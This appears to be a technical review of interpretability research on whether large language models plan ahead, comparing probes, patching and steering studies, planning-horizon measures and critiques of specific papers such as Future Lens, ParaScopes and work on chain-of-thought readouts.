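# Mechanistic Evidence for Planning in Large Language Models, and How Far It Holds Across Models, Tasks and Horizons

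## What planning means inside a model that writes one token at a time

In research on large language models, planning means choosing a later word or idea first and then writing towards it. Researchers ask whether models do this because models produce text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time, and developers train them to predict only the next token. In the usual example, a researcher gives the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model has to complete the couplet with a rhyming line, such as "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

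A model could get to that line in two ways. It could choose "rabbit" before writing any of it, then pick the hunger and the comparison because they lead to a rabbit. Or it could write a plausible sentence about wanting a carrot, token by token, and only near the end look for a word that fits and rhymes. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) call the first planning and the second improvisation in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*.

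The finished line reads the same either way, so researchers have to look at the numbers inside the model while it writes to tell which of the two happened. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for the carrot couplet in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, represented "rabbit" internally as a candidate ending before it began the second line. The team had guessed that it would improvise, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Hidden plans matter for oversight because people who monitor a model mostly read what it writes, and they would miss a plan that exists only in its internal numbers.

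### How the model produces a line

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes an update from these vectors and adds it to them. Researchers call the running sum at one token position the residual stream, and its value after a given layer a hidden state. In GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers, a hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

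A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately. After the last layer, a decoder turns the final vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary (50,400 in GPT-J-6B). The model outputs a token, usually one with a high score, appends it to the text and starts again. Running the text through all the layers once is called a forward pass and yields one token.

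This procedure doesn't rule out planning. Attention lets each position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions, but not later ones, so whatever the model computes at the line break after "grab it" stays available while it writes the second line. If those hidden states contain something like "rabbit", the model can use it when predicting every new token. Training rewards the model only for getting the next token right, but having "rabbit" available might well help it predict "starving". Whether models actually work this way is an empirical question.

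### The tools

A probe is a small predictor that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden state. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in". The hidden state at "in" leads the model to output "New", and the probe tries to predict the token after that, "York", from the same hidden state. If a probe succeeds on text outside its training data, the hidden state contains the information, but this doesn't show that the model uses it.

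The logit lens needs no training. It feeds a hidden state from a middle layer directly to the decoder, skipping the remaining layers, and produces scores for the whole vocabulary. If "rabbit" scores high at the line break, something in that vector already points towards the word. The readout is crude because a middle layer may not store information in the format the decoder expects, and several later methods put a small trained adapter between the hidden state and the decoder.

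Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in one of its internal vectors. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur et al., 2024) explains the method with two chess positions that differ in one small way, such as an added or missing piece. The network processes the original position, but at one layer the researchers replace the vector for one square with the corresponding vector from the altered position, then let the computation continue. If the output changes a lot, the original vector held information that the network needed. The same method works on a poem, using a vector from a line that ends in a different sound. If the two inputs differ in many respects, however, researchers can't tell which difference changed the output.

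Steering also alters a hidden state, but by adding a vector to it. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) use steering to move a model from one rhyme to another. They average the hidden states at one token over many lines that rhyme with "pain", and subtract the same average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiply the difference by 1.5, add it at a single token of a new prompt, and let the model continue without further changes. If the next line now ends in a word like "rain", the hidden state at that token mattered for the rhyme. Nainani and colleagues found that strong steering sometimes turned the output into nonsense, in which case researchers can't tell whether they removed a plan or just broke the model.

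Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder addresses this by converting a model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, from which it can reconstruct the activations. Each entry corresponds to a direction inside the model, called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, and may find, for example, that it represents rabbits. A transcoder also uses sparse features, but it takes an MLP's input and imitates the MLP's output. Researchers can then trace which features feed into which others, all the way to the output token, and switch one off to see what happens. Because a transcoder only imitates the MLP, Lindsey and colleagues treat the diagrams they draw from theirs as hypotheses to test on the original model.

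### Three standards of proof

These tools support claims of very different strength. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) separates planning-compatible representations, which a probe can detect, from causally active planning sites, which take patching to establish. A planning site is the token position where changing the hidden state changes the later word. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, add a demand about the words in between. Together this gives three standards, from weak to strong:

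1. A probe or lens can read the later word from an earlier hidden state.
2. That hidden state causes the later word, so that changing the one changes the other.
3. The hidden state also shapes the words in between, so that they lead to the later word.

Reading a later word from a model's activations is weak evidence of planning, because much text is predictable without a plan. Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that only ever outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, though nobody would call that planning.

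They also tested this on real models. They gave each model the first sentence of a short story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. For the open model Llama-3 8B, it reached an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first. They then patched the hidden states at that token, replacing all of them with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they patched, the story switched to the other animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal did not change.

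So the probe had picked up real information, but that information had little effect on the choice of animal, at least at that token. The experiment changed only one position, and a model might store the same information elsewhere in the prompt or work it out again later. Still, the result shows that a probe can score well even when changing the information it reads has little effect on the output.

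Definitions of forward planning differ slightly in whether they require a causal effect. Maar and colleagues define it as creating early representations that encode something about a later token, and they require a causal effect only for the planning to count as successful. Hanna and Ameisen include the effect in the definition, which is more useful. They define forward planning as an early internal representation of a later word or concept that causes the model to produce it. Backward planning means using that representation to choose the words in between so that they lead to the planned word or concept.

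Forward planning can occur without backward planning, as in Hanna and Ameisen's example, "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model that has read as far as "Texas" may already hold a representation of Austin. If deleting that representation stops the model from getting to "Austin", that is forward planning. But the representation played no part in producing "is", which the model would almost certainly have written anyway, since predicting it doesn't require knowing the capital's name.

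After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if it plans to write "accountant" and "a" if it plans to write "bookkeeper", so the planned noun can affect the article before it.

Many of the experiments use rhymes and articles because a test for backward planning is informative only where the goal constrains the words before it. In the animal stories, the goal hardly constrains them. Hanna and Ameisen quote a continuation with a "small, curious fox", but many animals could be described that way. A model could have selected "fox" well in advance without that showing in the sentence, so a negative result on such a task would be weak evidence against planning.

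Steering can disturb a sentence in many ways, so different words in the middle of a line are not enough to show backward planning. Researchers also have to show that the new words make the new ending more likely, a condition that Maar and colleagues include in their definition of successful planning.

### Four units for the planning horizon

The planning horizon is how far ahead a model plans. Researchers have measured it in at least four units.

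Most work on language models measures how far ahead a model plans by counting tokens. Pal and colleagues used a separate linear predictor for the next token and for each of the three after it. Nainani and colleagues count six tokens from the line break in Claude's carrot couplet to the point where the model predicts "rabbit". The distance also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measures it instead of setting it in advance, and reports a short distance for text from a synthetic grammar and a longer one for finding paths.

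*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures planning distance in steps of a chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Each step may contain many tokens. On tasks such as determining whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a sequence, a probe could reliably read the exact answer only in the last one or two steps.

For game-playing networks, the unit is the move. Jenner and colleagues count each player's move separately, so a full move in chess counts as two. Their network processes the whole board at once, with one input position per square, where a language model has one per token. It scores the legal moves without generating a sequence.

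Graph steps are the most abstract of the four. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses star-shaped graphs, with several equally long branches running out from a central node. The model gets the list of links and the end point of one branch, and has to name the first node on the path from the centre to that end point. All the branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to connect the end point to the centre link by link, within a single forward pass. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 managed this for branches of up to seven steps, with worked examples in the prompt and its written reasoning switched off.

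A planning horizon can be counted in graph steps, tokens or reasoning steps. A long horizon in one unit implies nothing about the others, so ranking studies by horizon would be meaningless. In the seven-step graph problem, the answer is the next thing the model outputs, so the horizon in tokens is about as short as possible, but the hidden computation is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. A rhyming word may be ten tokens away, yet one association from "grab it" to "rabbit" could supply it, and after that the model only has to keep the result available. Reasoning steps differ again because the model writes its intermediate results down and can read them back.

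### The objection of August 2025

By the summer of 2025, studies of probes, game-playing networks and Claude had reported evidence of planning. Nainani and colleagues objected that existing studies "assume fixed planning horizons and often focus on single prompts or narrow domains". In their introduction, they also objected to task-specific probes.

A fixed horizon is a distance that the experimenter picks before the test. A probe trained on the token four places ahead tests only that distance, so it would miss a plan for the token nine places ahead. Nainani and colleagues make this criticism of the probing work on language models and of the studies of chess and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

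Task-specific probes make comparison difficult. A probe that reads chess moves doesn't work on poems, so each new task needs its own probe. If two models then score differently, it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the models or the probes.

The objection to single prompts and narrow domains is about how far a result generalises. One couplet can show that planning happens, but not how often. Lindsey and colleagues would probably agree, since they present their case studies as existence proofs and call the selection biased.

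Testing only at a preset distance limits what a study can discover, but it doesn't invalidate a causal effect found at that distance. Findings from a narrow domain can also be valid, though it is doubtful whether they generalise.

The objection is broader in some parts of the paper than in others. The abstract says that existing studies in general assume fixed horizons. The introduction joins its complaints with "or", so only one of them has to apply to a given study. An appendix makes a stronger claim, that all prior studies either assume a fixed horizon or require task-specific probes. But the same appendix classifies the Claude study as "variable-horizon planning", with rhyme words stored an arbitrary number of tokens in advance, and that study used a transcoder, with no probe trained for rhymes. The objection may fit some earlier studies much better than others, and only going through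 the experiments can settle this.

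## Probes that read later text from a hidden state

The criticism of fixed horizons applies most directly to studies that train a probe to predict the token a set number of places ahead, because that number determines which token the probe learns to predict.

### How a probe for a later token works

The researchers have a model continue passages from a large sample of text, always choosing the highest-scoring token so that the continuation is the same every time. At each token position, they save the hidden state from one layer. For a probe that reads k tokens ahead, they pair the hidden state at position i with the token the model wrote at position i + k. When k = 1, this is the next token, which the model is about to output anyway.

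The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a table of weights W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary, and adds a list of offsets b. A function called softmax then turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Training adjusts W and b, but not the language model, so that the probe gives more probability to the token that the model wrote k places later. The researchers then run the probe on new text and measure how often the right token has the highest probability (top-1 accuracy) or one of the five highest (top-5 accuracy). They also need a baseline, because a probe that has learned only how common "the" and the comma are will still be right some of the time.

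The researcher sets k, the number of tokens ahead, when labelling the data. Testing another value means relabelling the data and training a new probe, usually one for every layer. The resulting curve of accuracy against distance covers only the distances tested, and it averages over positions. If a model's hidden states encoded text nine tokens ahead at the end of a line of verse but only one token ahead everywhere else, a k = 9 probe trained on mixed text would barely beat its baseline.

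### Future Lens: up to four tokens ahead

In 2023, Pal and colleagues used probes of this kind on GPT-J-6B to read four tokens ahead, counting the immediate next token. Affine probes (linear ones with an offset) were only part of the study, and they gave weaker results than its main method. Nainani and colleagues later summarised the study as an affine probe on GPT-2 that reads four tokens ahead, which names the wrong model and omits the main method.

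The team trained its linear probes on 100,000 token positions from the Pile, the text collection used to train GPT-J-6B, and tested them on another 1,000. It kept only positions where the model had predicted the next token correctly, so the sample probably over-represents predictable passages.

Pal and colleagues compared four ways of reading later tokens from a hidden state in GPT-J-6B. One linear probe predicted the later token directly. Another predicted the final hidden state at the later position and passed it to the model's own decoder. The other two methods transplanted the hidden state into the last token of an unrelated prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue from there. One used an ordinary phrase as the prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about". The other used a learned prompt, made of ten vectors that the researchers optimised to make the model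 reproduce the original continuation.

These are the top-1 accuracies that Pal and colleagues report, in per cent, each for the layer where the method did best:

| Method | Next token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |
| Fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Linear, through the decoder | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
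| Linear, straight to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |

A bigram model, which predicts from counts of adjacent token pairs, sets a baseline of 20.1% for the second token. The learned prompt more than doubles that baseline, while the fixed prompt barely beats it.

The rows of the table aren't directly comparable. When Pal and colleagues test a transplant method on a later token, they also give the model the correct tokens in between. For the fourth token, the model gets the transplanted hidden state plus the first three tokens of the real continuation, which would help predict the fourth even without the hidden state. This is probably why the fixed prompt gets better with distance, while the linear probes, which get only the hidden state, lose almost half their accuracy. The 46.9% therefore doesn't measure how often the hidden state alone specifies the fourth token. The linear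 probes' accuracy of about 15% is closer to what the hidden state supplies alone, although they may well miss information that isn't linearly encoded.

The learned prompt reads the second token best from the middle of the network, around layer 14 of 28, whereas the next token is easiest to read at the last layer. This is some evidence that the information about later tokens isn't just a by-product of the finished next-token prediction. However, accuracy rises from 26% where the model gives its next token a probability below 30% to 95% where that probability is above 90%, so much of the success comes from text that is easy to continue. Accuracy on multi-token names was about the same as elsewhere or slightly lower, so famous names don't explain the success.

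*Future Lens* calls its transplants causal interventions. They show that GPT-J-6B can produce later text from a hidden state moved into a different context. Unlike the patching experiments on poems and stories, they don't test whether the original continuation would have changed without that state. As evidence of planning, *Future Lens* therefore meets only the weakest of the three standards, that a later word is readable early. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the paper never called its result planning.

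Nainani and colleagues are right that this study fixed the horizon in advance, at four distances, and Pal and colleagues list the short range among their limitations. One small exception is that a learned prompt trained only on the second token also worked well on the third and fourth, so that method didn't need a new readout for every distance. The other part of the objection, about single prompts and narrow domains, doesn't apply because the test positions came from general text, although the study is narrow in that it used only one model.

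### Ordinary text at a distance of eight tokens

*Where's the Plan?*, a newer paper by Ma and Rui, tests probes on general text at longer distances. Ma and Rui sampled 1,200 sequences from the Pile and let the models continue them. They trained linear probes for several values of k on 1,000 of the sequences and tested them on the other 200. Their baseline was a unigram model, which predicts from how often each token occurs in the continuations and ignores the context.

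Top-5 accuracy fell steadily as k grew. At k = 8, the probes did no better than a baseline based on word frequencies at any layer in any of the three models. The researchers ran this experiment as a control for their work on rhyming couplets, where the rhyme comes on average eight tokens after the line break. The failure at k = 8 addresses a common worry that probes, with enough training, will predict later text from any hidden state.

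The result is weaker evidence that models hold no information about ordinary text eight tokens ahead. The probes were linear, a type that recovered much less than the learned prompt in *Future Lens*, and each had to learn to score every token in the vocabulary from only 1,000 sequences. They also had to predict the exact token, and a model could hold a good deal of information about the rest of a sentence without having determined whether its eighth token will be "of" or "in". The margins of error, about half a percentage point, are probably too small, because they are calculated as if some 21,000 test tokens were independent when they come from just 200 texts. The downward trend is large enough that this matters little.

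### The next paragraph

*Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues, 2024) looks for the gist of later text, a less strict target than the exact token. The researchers moved hidden states into a new context to see what the model would write from them. According to a summary in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), this study found that tokens where the context shifts may encode information about the next paragraph.

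*ParaScopes*, a follow-up by Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), tested the idea on a much larger scale. The researchers had Meta's instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B generate up to a million texts and saved its hidden states at the single token that marks each break between paragraphs.

They used two readouts. The first needs no training. They gave a fresh copy of the model a prompt containing only a paragraph break, replaced the hidden states at that break with the saved ones at every layer, and let the copy write up to 128 tokens. For the second, they trained a linear map from the hidden states to the vector that SONAR, a separate text autoencoder, assigns to the paragraph that actually followed. SONAR can turn vectors back into text, so the map's output is readable too.

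For comparison, Pochinkov and colleagues gave the model the empty prompt plus the first few real tokens of the paragraph and had it generate the rest. They scored each text by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the true paragraph, where 1 is the maximum. The empty prompt alone scored 0.20, the transplanted hidden states 0.43, five real tokens 0.50 and the linear map 0.55. A model given the whole preceding text scored 0.82.

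So a hidden state at the paragraph break carries roughly as much information about the paragraph as five of its tokens. This figure doesn't measure how far ahead the model plans. The opening words of a paragraph usually reveal its subject, and the readouts mostly recovered the subject. A second language model, acting as judge, found that 76% of the texts from the linear map were at least in a related field, compared with 4% for the empty prompt. Only 3% of the linear map's texts shared details with supporting facts, compared with 17% of texts that started from five real tokens. The texts from the transplants were in a related field less often than the linear map's (43%) but shared such details more often (15%).

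A simpler explanation for much of this is that the hidden state stores the document's subject. The prompts specified a title and topics, and the next paragraph will usually stay on the same subject. The empty prompt gives no subject at all. The most informative comparison would have been with text from a model given the document's subject but no information about the next paragraph, and none of the comparison texts were generated this way.

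The team's experiments with a change of topic partly fill the gap. They had Google's Gemma-2-9B write two paragraphs on unrelated subjects, such as blockchain and Mayan architecture, and applied the transplant method at each token within ten tokens of the break. Averaged over 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. Because the two subjects were unrelated, the hidden state at the break must contain something more specific than the general subject of the document. Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the model is "relatively myopic" and mostly forms its plan for a paragraph when it reaches that paragraph.

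That conclusion is plausible, but the method is biased towards it. A hidden state from the middle of a sentence mainly serves to finish that sentence, so a model that continues from it will naturally stay on the old topic, even if the state also encodes the new one. The paper notes that plans may be spread over many tokens. It's also unclear how much of the planning the model does itself. In a related test of which layers matter, the prompt instructed the model to write first about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. A model following that instruction has to keep track of which topic comes next, but the topic was given in the prompt.

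Results for whole documents were weak. A linear map from the hidden state at the end of the prompt produced a rough outline of the document. The outline's subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% of the outlines shared even minimal details with the real outline.

In most of these experiments, the researchers fixed the horizon at the next paragraph. The topic-change experiment instead measures how early the information appears. Both readouts produce free text, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance which property of the paragraph to look for.

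### Properties of a whole answer

Dong and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt to predict a property of the model's entire upcoming answer, rather than text at a set distance ahead. The six properties were the length of the answer, the number of steps in a maths solution, the animal that a story introduces, the option chosen in a multiple-choice question after some reasoning, whether the model would get a hard question right, and whether its verdict on a factual claim would be correct.

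The probes were small neural networks with one hidden layer, slightly more flexible than a linear probe. The team tried them on every layer of four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each in a raw and an instruction-tuned version. Predictions of length and step count correlated strongly with the real values in the tuned models and more weakly in the raw ones. Probes for the other four properties beat random guessing. Larger models within a family gave better results, at least for the properties tested at several sizes.

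The paper gives good evidence against the suspicion that the probes work out the predictions themselves instead of reading them from the hidden state. Accuracy stopped improving once a probe had between 8 and 32 hidden units, depending on the property, and a network that small can't do much reasoning of its own. Probes trained on one dataset also worked, though less well, on another, such as a different collection of maths problems.

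Neither answer rules out that the probes read properties of the question. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" calls for a long reply, and a maths problem with many quantities will take more steps whichever dataset it comes from. If a hidden state represents the question's type and difficulty, a probe could use it to predict length, step count and correctness fairly well before the model had planned any of its answer. Beating random guessing doesn't exclude this possibility. A better baseline would be a predictor that uses only the text of the prompt.

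Dong and colleagues argue that the information builds up across layers, which suggests learned computation rather than simple statistical correlation. But this buildup could also occur because a model needs many layers to work out how hard a question is.

The paper makes a similar point with an experiment that asked the models to estimate the length of their own answers. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual lengths, and most tuned models did only slightly better, while the probes did well. The paper interprets this as a gap between what a model plans and what it can report. The comparison is a bit unfair, because each probe was trained on many examples of its model's answers and their lengths, and the model had no such training.

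To get more examples, the team also cut answers off several tokens before the revealing word, such as the animal's name, and saved the hidden state at the cut. Each shortened answer went into the same split as its original, so this didn't leak test answers into training. But the test sets apparently mixed hidden states from the end of the prompt with others from shortly before the revealing word, where prediction should be easier. These easier examples can't explain all of the probes' accuracy, because the team also ran a separate experiment on two of the properties, applying the probes at different points along the answer. Accuracy was high at the start, dipped in the middle and rose again towards the end.

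The researchers in this study fixed the property each probe predicted, not a distance ahead in the text, so "fixed horizon" is a poor description. The animal can appear almost anywhere in the sentence, and a property like length has no position at all. The complaint about task-specific probes fits very well, because each property needed its own probe.

### Readable without being planned

Hanna and Ameisen also object to all of these studies because a probe can predict later text that the model hasn't yet represented. This objection would hold even if every probe covered every distance. In their example, a model counts 0, 2, 4, 6, and to write 6 it only has to represent the 4 before it. But the fourth number after 4 will be 12, so a probe can learn to output "12" from a hidden state that contains only "4". An even simpler case is a model that always writes the same token, whose future tokens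 a probe could predict perfectly at any distance.

Ordinary text is less regular, but the same thing can happen in it. From the last word of "Marty McFly from", the readout in *Future Lens* produces "Back to the Future". GPT-J-6B may have stored the film title there as a target for later text. It may equally have stored only an association between the character and the film, from which the title follows one token at a time. Features that help predict the next token may also happen to be informative about later ones, an explanation that other researchers have tested by changing how models are trained. Stronger baselines help by showing how much of the later text can be predicted from the visible text alone. They can't settle the question, because a model may represent much more about the current text than a baseline does.

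A representation that encodes later text may still have no effect on what the model writes. In Hanna and Ameisen's animal-story experiment, patching the last token of the prompt rarely changed the animal. They took the task from Dong and colleagues, so the result is strong evidence against planning for one of the six properties at the position where the plan was supposed to be, but it leaves the other five untested. Dong and colleagues had called the causal question a primary challenge for future work, which fits poorly with their claim that models plan part of their answer as soon as they have read the prompt.

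Part of the disagreement is about what "planning" means. Pochinkov and colleagues define planning at a given scale as the presence of decodable information about content at that scale before the model writes it. They say that this definition leaves the mechanism aside, and they acknowledge that a sufficiently complex probe might infer plans that aren't there. But by their definition, the model that counts in twos is planning, and further ahead than any model in these studies, which seems a good reason to prefer a stricter definition.

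Some uses of these probes don't require the stricter definition. Dong and colleagues suggest using theirs to allocate computing time or catch likely errors early, and a forecast of an answer's length is useful to a model's operator even if it is based entirely on the question. An overseer who wants to know what a model is aiming at needs more than such a forecast. According to Hanna and Ameisen, most of this work looks for a goal inside the model rather than for reasoning directed at that goal.

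## Studies that measure how far ahead the information reaches

To measure how far ahead the information in a model's hidden states reaches, researchers have to use the same method at many distances. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University did this in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, published in September 2025, a month after Nainani and colleagues' objection. They trained small models from scratch, using the architecture of OpenAI's GPT-3 Small, and measured how much information a model's processing of the prompt shares with its internal state at each later token.

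### Turning hidden states into codes

The method compares the hidden states from reading the prompt (at every position, in every layer but the last) with the final-layer hidden state that produces a particular later token. The prompt's hidden states contain so many numbers (about 590,000 in one task) that statistical relationships are very hard to estimate directly. The researchers therefore compressed the prompt's states into a single label, and did the same for each later state.

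It used a vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE. An encoder network turns the hidden states into a short vector. The VQ-VAE replaces this vector with the nearest one from a learned list, the codebook, and a decoder network approximately reconstructs the hidden states from that entry alone. Training adjusts the encoder, codebook and decoder so that the entries preserve as much information about the hidden states as possible. The code is the chosen entry's number. For the horizon measurements, the codebook had 256 entries for prompts and 64 for later states.

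The researchers then counted how often each prompt code a occurred together with each later code b, and calculated the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum covers all pairs of codes. It is zero if the prompt code gives no information about the later code, and it grows the more one code narrows down what the other could be. The team calculated the sum for each later token and divided it by the largest value in the same experiment, so the highest score in each experiment is 1.

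A probe can falsely suggest planning in a model that always writes the same token. Mutual information is zero for that model, because there is no uncertainty about later tokens to reduce. It can still falsely suggest planning in Hanna and Ameisen's model that counts in twos, because if the sequences start from different numbers, each number determines the later ones.

The compression also loses a lot of detail. On one path-finding task, the error in the rebuilt prompt states was 75% of the size of the originals. However, the estimates ranked cases correctly on artificial data where the researchers knew the true mutual information. They compare scores only within a task and don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning.

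### A steep curve for grammar, a flatter one for paths

The grammar task used artificial sentences of 16 to 67 tokens, and the model had to continue each one from its first 8 to 24 tokens. The prompt shared the most information with the state that produces the next token. Ten tokens later, the score for shared information had dropped to about a fifth of that level. A model more than twice as large, with 0.3 billion parameters, showed the same rapid drop.

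In the path-finding task, the prompt lists the links of a graph in random order, and the model writes a path from node 1 to node 2, one token per node. Short paths have two intermediate nodes and long paths have four. On short paths, the prompt shared more information with the second intermediate node than with the first, and on long paths the scores for later nodes stayed comparatively high, so the information didn't fall steadily with distance. The team suggests that the model works backwards from the goal, as a person might.

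At least part of this has a simpler explanation. The goal is always node 2, and the program that generates the graphs never attaches distracting branches to it, so only two nodes border the goal. A model can find both by looking up which links contain a 2. The first intermediate node is harder to find, because several nodes border the start and not all of them lead to the goal. A backward search would begin with the same look-up, so we can't tell from the curve whether the model does a full search or only this first step.

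The result shows that the horizon depends on the task. The curve for long paths is flatter than the grammar curve, but no one has shown that it extends further. The long paths have only four intermediate nodes, so their curve covers fewer tokens.

The team also trained versions of its models to predict several tokens at once, four in the grammar task and two in path-finding. In the grammar task, the information declined slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. On long paths, it was spread slightly more evenly, and accuracy was much higher, at 85% compared with 60% for ordinary next-token training. The researchers still found no consistent difference between the two kinds of training. A model could come close to 60% just by picking a route at random and then following the links, because two of the three main routes in each long graph lead to the goal.

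The abstract also mentions natural language, but the study gives no planning horizon for it. The team instead used ordinary web text to measure which parts of the preceding text share information with the state that produces the next token. The most recent 16 tokens shared the most, and most of that came from the last one.

### Paths the model didn't take

Each graph has two correct paths that share only the start and goal nodes, and at least one decoy that leads elsewhere. For the problems the model solved, the team measured the information that the prompt's hidden states shared with the correct path the model had not written, then divided it by the information those states shared with a decoy.

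| Task | Training | Unused correct path relative to decoy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short paths | Next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| Short paths | Several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| Long paths | Next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| Long paths | Several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above 1, so the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The drop in the ratio from short to long paths is hard to interpret because the team compressed each short path into one code but averaged over separate nodes for each long path.

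The researchers conclude that the model keeps alternatives available. *Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such signals, lists other reasons a hidden state may expose a valid alternative: the state encodes relations in the environment, the model worked out where the alternative leads, or a decoder learned to reconstruct it. Encoded relations may be enough to explain the result on these graphs. Both correct paths end next to the goal and the decoy doesn't, so a model that has looked up the goal's neighbours has information about both correct paths, even if it never compared them.

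The horizon curves have a similar problem. Early hidden states encode the links, and the links largely determine the later nodes, so the early states will share information with the later nodes even if the model works out each node only when it reaches it. The model could do that because the links stay available through attention while it writes. To show that the model prepared something in advance, the researchers would have needed to alter the early states and see whether the path changed, which they didn't do.

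### Reading the answer during a chain of thought

Paths and artificial sentences are a long way from how people use language models. Xu and colleagues at Tencent's WeChat AI studied written reasoning in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (a different team from the one behind *The Depth Ceiling*). Their probe, Tele-Lens, passes a hidden state h through a small trained adapter and then through the model's own decoder:

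p = softmax(GeLU((h + e)A)BL)

A reduces the vector to 256 numbers, GeLU is a simple non-linear function, B expands the result back to the vector's original size, and L is the decoder, which stays unchanged. The optional vector e specifies which later token to predict. The team trained separate adapters for each layer to predict the next eight tokens, the total length of the reasoning, or the final answer.

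It used 12 tasks covering counting, maths, logic and general knowledge. Every task has a fixed set of possible answers, so the researchers converted the maths problems to multiple choice. They tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, and a 7-billion-parameter model they trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The smaller model's reasoning averages about 1,300 characters, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3-32B. The researchers regard the smaller model as an upper bound on how well a model could plan these tasks.

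The best evidence for a short horizon comes from Parity, where the model has to say whether a digit occurs an even or odd number of times. Both models count through the sequence in writing. After the second-last digit, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 in both, which is about chance. After the last digit, this rose to 0.97 in the trained model and 0.94 in Qwen3-32B. The whole sequence is in the prompt, so at the second-last digit the models had their running count and needed to check only one more digit. The probe results show no sign that they had already done this. The probe could have missed something, but it decoded the answer accurately one digit later.

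This matters less for planning than it may seem. A model writing a rhyme can choose its target word, but in Parity the input fixes the answer and the model has to work it out. Qwen3-32B gets 47% of Parity problems right without written reasoning, so it apparently can't compute the answer before writing out the steps. That would prevent it from storing the answer early, however well it plans in other situations.

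The other two targets also gave little sign of a long plan. The probe's top five guesses included the right token more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell with distance. It fell less on Parity and Cycle (a task about whether two points lie on the same loop), where the trained model's reasoning follows a template. Here the researchers did choose the range, and they tested no further than eight tokens ahead. *Where's the Plan?* found a similar decline on ordinary text with the same measure. Both studies count distance in tokens, so the distances are comparable, but the probes and texts differ too much to compare the accuracies.

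The probe did not reliably predict the length of the reasoning on most tasks. It worked well for the trained model on Parity and on Subsum, a task about adding up numbers, but on both tasks a longer input takes more steps. It did poorly on Cycle, where the length of the reasoning depends on how far apart the two points are, which can't be inferred from the length of the input. This supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' length probes partly detect properties of the question.

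### Tasks on which the answer is readable early

On some tasks, information about the final answer does appear early. The Tele-Lens probe's accuracy rises sharply near the start of the reasoning on CommonsenseQA and MMLU, two collections of mostly knowledge-based questions. Qwen3-32B answers 78% and 79% of these questions correctly, respectively, without any written reasoning, so it often has little to work out.

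The WeChat team calls this early signal a vague "gist" and argues that it doesn't come from a precise plan, because the early probe is less accurate than the model answering directly. That isn't a strong argument, since a probe may fail to read everything a hidden state contains. The signal was also good enough to be useful. The team had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever the early probe was confident, which happened on 16% of CommonsenseQA questions, 12% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Average accuracy over the 12 tasks fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

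Other studies found a similar dependence on the task. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers trained linear probes on hidden states from before the reasoning began, in five Gemma and Qwen models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The probes' AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was at least 0.98 for questions about anachronisms but between 0.69 and 0.88 for logical deduction, the task on which written reasoning helped most. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that the final answer was readable from the beginning on MMLU, while on harder tasks the probe's confidence grew as the written reasoning progressed.

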